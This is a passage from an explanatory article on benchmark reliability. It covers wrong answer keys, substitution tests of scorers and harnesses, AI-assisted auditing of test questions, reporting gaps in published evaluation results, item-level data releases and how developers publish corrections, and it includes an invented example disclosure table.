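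The earlier study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a similar result with older models. At least 36 of its 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to seven MMLU-Pro questions, and six of the seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. But most of the 160 questions that all 37 models failed had a correct answer key.

How much a unanimous dispute proves depends on how hard the test is. Let f be the share of wrong keys, u the chance that the models unanimously dispute a wrong key, and v the chance that they unanimously make the same mistake on a sound question. Then:

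share of disputes caused by wrong keys = fu / (fu + (1 − f)v)

On MMLU, f is about 3%, u about 40% and v at most about 0.1%, so nearly all disputes come from wrong keys. On harder tests, v can be much larger. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) gave medical questions to eight models. On MedXpertQA, a particularly difficult set, the models agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of these shared answers (23% of the whole test) were wrong by the answer key. If f and u were the same as on MMLU, wrong keys would explain only about one in twenty of these disputes.

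Fewer models also give weaker evidence. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) describes a study in which two models checked 87 clinical pharmacology questions. Its published percentages imply that the two models jointly disputed the answer keys for 11 questions. Only 6 of those questions were faulty, and the models missed another 11 faulty ones.

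### Replacing one component

A substitution test measures how much a result depends on a component:

1. Save every model's answers, along with the settings of the original run.
2. Replace one component and keep everything else the same.
3. Calculate the change in each model's score.
4. Compare the changes. If they differ between models, the component can affect rankings as well as levels.

Hidden dependence can be detected by replacing a shared component and checking whether the results change, as in a bridge run between two versions of a benchmark. The scorer is the easiest component to replace, because the models don't have to be run again. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, had three AI judges mark the same answers from nine models. No model's score changed by more than 1.6 points, and only one pair of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking.

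In *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), replacing the grader changed results by as much as 22 points on MMAD, a test of finding industrial defects in images. Scores changed only when a model surrounded its answer with other text, which the graders handled differently. Three models that answered with a plain option letter were unaffected. Testing only such models would have missed the problem, so evaluators should include models that answer in different styles.

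Changing one component at a time can also miss faults that depend on a combination. Suppose Model A gets these scores on the hospital benchmark:

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 58% | 60% |
| New harness | 61% | 70% |

Replacing only the scorer raises the score from 58% to 60%, and replacing only the harness raises it to 61%, so an evaluator might expect 63% with both. The actual score is 70%, because the new harness leads to longer answers that only the new scorer can parse.

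A substitution test cannot show by itself which version is right. It also cannot detect a fault that both versions share. If two answer keys come from the same textbook, swapping one for the other will not reveal the textbook's mistakes.

An evaluator can also replace the model with a program that submits an empty answer and changes no files. This program should score zero. If it passes a coding task, the hidden tests don't check whether the problem was fixed. When a customer service agent has to refuse a refund that the rules forbid, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so a scorer that checks only the database gives full credit to an agent that never replied. Such faults also affect rankings, because a model that gives up can beat one that tries and makes a mistake.

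The do-nothing check takes almost no effort, but it only finds tasks that give credit for no work. A useful second check is to submit the reference solution, which should pass every task and will fail if files are missing or tools are broken. Neither check detects hidden tests that are too strict, because the reference solution always passes them.

A related test removes part of the question. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models with and without the images on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen because they supposedly can't be answered without an image. On 20.2% of the questions, the models were exactly as accurate without the image, but on more than half of these, all three models were wrong both times. Chance could explain most of the 20.2%, since randomly reassigning the image-free results to other questions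 gave 17.0% on average. All three models answered only 26 questions correctly without the image.

### Using AI models to inspect and repair questions

Researchers increasingly use AI models to check benchmark questions because people can't reread them all. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that checks multiple-choice questions for three flaws: the question appears online, the options give away the answer, or the wording breaks one of 19 rules that educators use. The paper compares 23 models and several search services with human judgments. The table shows the strongest model for each check. The third column gives the accuracy of giving every question the same verdict, and kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

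| Check | Model's accuracy | Same verdict every time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question appears online (GPT-5 with Google) | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Options give away the answer (GPT-5) | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors in student exams (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |

The last row shows why accuracy alone is misleading. Most student exam questions obey most rules, so a tool that never reports an error is right 93% of the time without finding any errors. Moore and Diana make the same point about an older tool, SAQUET, whose 94.1% accuracy was only one percentage point higher than it would have been if the tool had never reported an error.

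BenchMarker's judgments are good enough for choosing which questions people should review first, but not for deleting questions automatically. Most of its rules concern wording, so a clearly written question with a wrong answer key can pass.

AI models often introduced new errors when they repaired flawed test questions. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and told them which errors to fix. The share of questions with at least two writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had an error that the original did not.

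Some of these new errors may be false alarms, because AI judges also checked the repairs. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 4% of rule checks on sound wording, it will report at least one false error in about half of the questions.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is real, though. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options for MMLU's questions. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the stored answer is "zero". The language model added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a tested model that understands the question can still be marked wrong. BenchMarker counted more than one correct option in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions.

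### Can models check a benchmark that tests models?

Using models to audit benchmarks is partly circular. If models share a misconception, they will give the same wrong answer even when the key is correct, and a model auditor may confirm their mistake. Degtiarev and colleagues found that when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling the questions. If models memorised a wrong answer from the key during training, they will agree with the key and the error will not be flagged. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found signs of this, because models sometimes gave the key's answer to questions where it was wrong.

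*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes an audit of 100 questions about images that shows how large the first problem can be. People had already established why a model failed each question. Three AI judges then answered the questions without seeing the stored labels or the model's answers. They disputed 35 of the 37 wrong labels, but also 12 of the 45 correct ones. Changing every label they disputed would have made more than a quarter of the correct labels wrong.

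Controls help only if they resemble the questions under suspicion. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys for medical questions without knowing how other models had answered. It flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had failed and none of 60 that all had solved. The second result offers limited reassurance, because an auditor with knowledge similar to the models' was unlikely to object to keys they had all matched. Difficult questions whose keys specialists had already confirmed would have been a better control.

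Disputed questions are also a selected sample, so their error rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the difference on ImageNet, where people had checked the labels of all 50,000 validation images. Among the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. Those images contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro had the same limitation.

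Checking results against evidence from outside the models can expose shared errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, then compared the keys with the original exam papers. Two keys were wrong. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or another question that the models didn't have. *Unanimously Wrong* tested whether documents with opposing evidence could expose shared mistakes. Models abandoned 14% to 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers after reading them, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Merely telling them to argue the other side changed none of 746 answers. Because models kept most of their wrong answers even after reading the documents, this method can supplement human review but not replace it.

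To estimate how many errors a benchmark contains, specialists also need to check a random sample of the questions that the models did not unanimously dispute. If 158 of MMLU's 5,406 questions have wrong keys, as estimated above, about 95 of them are among the 5,337 questions in this group. A random sample of 200 would contain three or four wrong keys on average, which is enough to show that errors remain, but a precise estimate would need a larger sample.

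## What should a report disclose about the components it reuses?

A report on an AI evaluation should identify every component the evaluation reuses, so that readers can check which other results share each component and whether anyone has found a fault in it. Few published results include enough information for readers to do this.

### What published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (the rule for calculating the score), and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The standard was low, since most results had to include only the temperature and maximum output length. Agent results also had to include the harness and the plan and limits for the run, but none included the plan or the limits.

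Developers' own entries had the largest gaps. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

Ghosh and colleagues also checked the documentation of the benchmarks themselves, looking for 28 pieces of information about each one. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, the equivalent of three. Most of this information comes from standard descriptions called benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median therefore mainly shows that most benchmarks have no card yet, and a benchmark with a thorough paper but no card could still score 10.7%.

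The missing settings may also be a less serious problem than they appear. Many of the results come from leaderboards, and a developer may have published the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the database. The figures measure what readers can find in one place, not everything developers have disclosed. They also don't independently confirm the earlier finding by Batzner and colleagues that 98% of entries don't identify the service or software that ran the model, because both analyses use the same database.

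### How often do reported scores agree?

For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several parties had, Ghosh and colleagues flagged differences of more than 5% of the metric's scale, which is five points on a percentage scale. They give two very different rates of disagreement:

| What they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one flagged difference (about 65) | All pairs with several reporting parties (about 900) | 7.2% |
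| Groups of scores with a flagged difference (94) | Groups with scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric (181) | 51.9% |

Each of the 181 groups belongs to a single pair, so more than 700 of the 900 pairs had no directly comparable scores, presumably because the parties used different metrics or parts of the benchmark. The 7.2% figure includes those pairs as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure is a better measure of how often two comparable scores differ.

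The answer is still rough because the threshold doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, such as AIME 2024, two more correct answers are enough to exceed it. The paper's counts for MMLU-Pro are also inconsistent. Its text reports large differences between parties for 6 models, but its screenshot of the website shows 82 out of 172. Some of the differences are far too large to be due to chance, though. Artificial Analysis gave QwQ-32B 76.4% on MMLU-Pro, while the entry from the Open LLM Leaderboard was 12.0%.

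### Following one score from headline to metric

Evaluation Cards is also a public website that lets readers trace a score to its origin. Ghosh and colleagues use the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH as an example. "MATH" could refer to several tests, so the website gives the score a path with five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Entry for this score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
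| Composite | A collection that includes the benchmark | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The rule for calculating the score | Accuracy |

The website then adds four signals:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether the settings for running the test again are present. At least one is missing for 202 of GPT-5's 213 results.
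- **Completeness** is the average over the 28 pieces of information about the benchmark. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and some can be partly complete.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and whether there is a second report.
- **Comparability** shows whether reported scores differ by more than the threshold.

Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, and their results range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The comparability signal is calculated like this:

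(highest score − lowest score) / range of the scale = (98.9 − 84.7) / 100 = 0.142

This is well above 0.05, so the website shows a warning and lists any recorded differences in the settings. The highest score, 98.9%, comes from Artificial Analysis, the same source as the 99.4% in the headline. No level of the path covers the date or settings of a run, so the path doesn't explain the difference between the two scores.

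The paths also depend on matching names correctly. In random samples of 200, the matching software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two different benchmarks can create a false disagreement, while failing to recognise two names for the same benchmark can hide a real one.

### Which shared components the cards reveal

The paths make it easy to see when several leaderboards use the same benchmark. If a model leads on three leaderboards, for example, a reader can see that all three include MMLU-Pro. The website also labels averages, such as the mean score of the HELM suite, as summaries and leaves them out of its own averages. Otherwise, the same MMLU-Pro result would count once by itself and again as part of the mean.

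A human baseline that two benchmarks share is much harder to find. Suppose a second hospital benchmark reuses the 74% from the twelve analysts. Benchmark cards have a text field for baseline results, so one card might say "analysts: 74%" and the other "professional performance: 74%", with nothing to link the two entries. The website could solve this by giving each human baseline its own identifier, as it already does for models and benchmarks.

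Placing MMLU-Pro in the same family as MMLU shows that the two are related, but not which questions they share or whether a wrong answer passed from one to the other. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the cards have no separate field for contamination. The signals also cannot detect a faulty answer key that several organisations share.

### What other reporting formats cover

Other formats describe different parts of an evaluation, so they are more useful together than as alternatives:

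| Format | What it describes | Reused components it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | One run of a test | Dataset, harness and its version, AI judge, and whether the score was copied | No link to the baseline used for comparison |
| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Data sources, labelling, baseline results and similar benchmarks | Mostly free text, which software can't reliably link |
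| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in a developer's report | Human baseline, graders and changes to the standard test | No list of other results that use the same components |
| International network's guidance | Running an existing automated test | Versions of the test, code and model, the provider and full logs | Mainly about keeping records, not publishing them |

Every Eval Ever, the format behind the database of Batzner and colleagues, has a particularly useful field that distinguishes scores produced by a new run from scores copied from a paper or leaderboard. The format also records how each score was calculated, which matters when people copy numbers. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. From the same predictions, Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who compared a copied per-token score with a new per-word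 score would find a large difference even if the model were the same.

The format can also store a checksum for each item, calculated from the question and its stored answer together. If two benchmarks contain the same question and answer, their checksums for that item will match, even if the benchmarks have different names. But if one benchmark's maintainers correct the answer, the checksums will no longer match. Separate checksums for the question and the answer would show that only the answer differs. One popular harness already produces these, and Every Eval Ever keeps them when it imports that harness's results.

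BenchmarkCards are easier to produce now that a language model can write them from papers and dataset pages. The software that does this checks the facts on each card but not whether the card leaves out something important, so an omission can mislead readers about every result on that benchmark.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 28 criteria for safety tests on chemical and biological weapons. It is the strictest of these formats on human baselines. Under its criteria, developers should describe who took part, how they were recruited and motivated, and how the participants' test differed from the model's. This overlaps with the more detailed checklist by Wei and colleagues.

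Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, later applied its 23 criteria to developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, but none met the other seven. No report included an example question or full details of how the developer prompted the model.

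Changing a reused test can alter a report's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, but it had used an easier version in which the model picks one answer. In SecureBio's usual format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so readers at the time could not have known that the easier version might hide the improvement.

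Reed and colleagues had a similar problem when they added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The virologists had taken the harder version of the test and Gemini the easier one, so the chart makes Gemini look better relative to the virologists than it should. The caption states this, so readers can discount the comparison.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to label each version of an evaluation and to save the model's full output, the AI judge's output, the settings and the exact version of the code. It also recommends tuning prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. A report should disclose whether the evaluator did this, because tuning prompts on the test questions can inflate the score.

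The Network's guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and still links to the initial public draft from January 2026. *Evaluation Cards* lists AI 800-2 under the title of AI 800-1, a different NIST document about misuse, so readers following that reference can search by number instead.

### The case for publishing results for each item

An overall score doesn't show which questions a model got right, so readers can't recalculate it when someone finds a faulty question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each question, the model's response, its score and the test conditions. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

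One analysis of this collection found a fault that overall scores would have hidden. A task in bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped the questions by which models tended to answer them correctly. The groups closely matched the answers: one contained almost only questions with the answer "wolf", another only "sheep", and the third mostly "mouse" and "cat". Success therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, not only on its ability to reason. For example, a model biased towards saying that animals fear wolves would gain points from that bias.

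The most serious objection to publishing questions and answers is that it makes them more likely to enter training data. The paper argues that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that outsiders can check for signs of leakage more easily when the data is public. But filtering works only if developers want to do it, and some recent models can recite large parts of public benchmarks. The paper's other suggestions are more convincing: keeping some questions private, giving access only to approved researchers, or publishing after a delay.

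Evaluators can also publish much of the useful information without releasing the questions. If an item turns out to be faulty, readers can recalculate the score from a list of item numbers, checksums and pass/fail results. For multiple-choice tests, the list should leave out the option each model chose, since a chosen option marked as correct reveals the answer.

Some questions are too dangerous to publish because they contain information about weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues add that a single example with the dangerous parts removed can show readers the kind of task the model faced. An outside statement is a reasonable substitute for publishing the details if it includes a description of what the body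 examined. For a reused test, the statement should cover the answer key and the human baseline as well as the model's score.

Cost is a weaker objection, because the responses already exist when the test ends. Evaluators have to convert, check and upload them, and somebody has to maintain the archive, but nobody has to run the model again. Losing the responses can be more expensive, because anyone who needs them has to repeat the test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating a typical test of short questions costs between $0.02 and $1.60 per model. Agent tests cost much more. One full run of CocoaBench, which tests general-purpose agents, cost between $111 and $342, depending on the model and harness.

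Small organisations may still be unable to publish everything, and the Network does not specify what they should do first. A good first step is to publish the pass or fail result for each numbered item, which takes little space and reveals little about the questions.

### How to publish a correction

Developers sometimes find a mistake after their report is out. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on that model, has a dated list of changes on its second page. On 24 November 2025, the day the model came out, Anthropic corrected two statements about ARC-AGI-1, a test made of visual puzzles:

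- A chart had shown scores on the public test puzzles. Anthropic replaced them with scores on a semi-private set, as reported by the foundation that runs the test.
- The card had said that Anthropic trained the model only on the public training puzzles. In fact, the training data also included the public test puzzles.

These corrections matter because the original chart showed results on puzzles the model may have seen in training, and the original text would have led readers to believe it hadn't seen them. The notice says that Anthropic did not train on the semi-private set, so the new scores don't have this problem.

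The notice is easy to find, states what was wrong and points to the page with the explanation. But it doesn't give the old and new scores side by side, so someone who copied a number from the first version can't tell from the notice how far off it was. It also doesn't say whether the old scores appeared elsewhere.

Batzner and colleagues propose a system that would help with copied scores. Nobody may change an accepted entry in their database. A corrected result gets a new entry, and the old one stays online with a link to its replacement. Entries based on faulty data get a retraction label and a short reason. If people disagree about a result, both versions can stay, with a note about the dispute. They had not yet had to use this process for a dispute when they described it.

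For the hospital benchmark, a complete notice could be as short as this:

> 9 March: The benchmark's makers corrected ten stored answers, updating the answer key from version 1.0 to 1.1. We regraded Model A's saved answers, and its score rose from 58% to 62%. The makers regraded the analysts' answers, and the analysts' score rose from 74% to 78%. We no longer have our previous model's answers, so its score of 41% still uses key 1.0. The published scores for Models B and C also use key 1.0.

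### A disclosure table for one result

The developer of Model A could then publish the following table with the corrected score of 62%. All the details are invented.

| Component | Source | Version | Re-run or copied | Known faults | Other results that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and spreadsheets | Benchmark's makers | 1.0, all 200 items | Run with Model A | Public since last year, so models may have seen them | Models B and C, analysts |
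| Answer key | Benchmark's makers | 1.1 | Saved answers graded again | Ten errors corrected; other 190 answers not rechecked | Analysts; Models B and C used 1.0 |
| Environment | Benchmark's makers | 1.0, checksum published | Rebuilt for every item | None found; reference solutions pass | Models B and C |
| Harness | Developer | 2.3 | Run with Model A | Prompts tuned on 20 separate questions | None known |
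| AI judge for written explanations | Outside company | Fixed version from January | Run with Model A | Disagreed with human graders on 6 of 50 answers | Model C |
| Previous model's score, 41% | Developer's earlier report | Key 1.0, basic harness | Copied | Answers not saved, so not graded again | Claimed improvement of Model A |
| Analysts' score, 78% | Benchmark's makers | Twelve analysts, key 1.1 | Copied | Time limit not recorded | Models B and C, which cite the old 74% |

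The table shows that Model A and the analysts answered the same questions and were scored with the same corrected key, so different keys don't explain the 16-point gap between them. The unknown time limit could still explain part of it. Model A's 21-point lead over the previous model is much less reliable, because the two scores use different keys and harnesses. Correcting the key for only one of them added four points to the lead.

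The last column will always be incomplete, since the developer can't know who will use the same answer key in the future. If each component had a public identifier and version number, later evaluators could add their own results to the list. The benchmark's makers could then use the list to notify evaluators if someone found an eleventh wrong answer.
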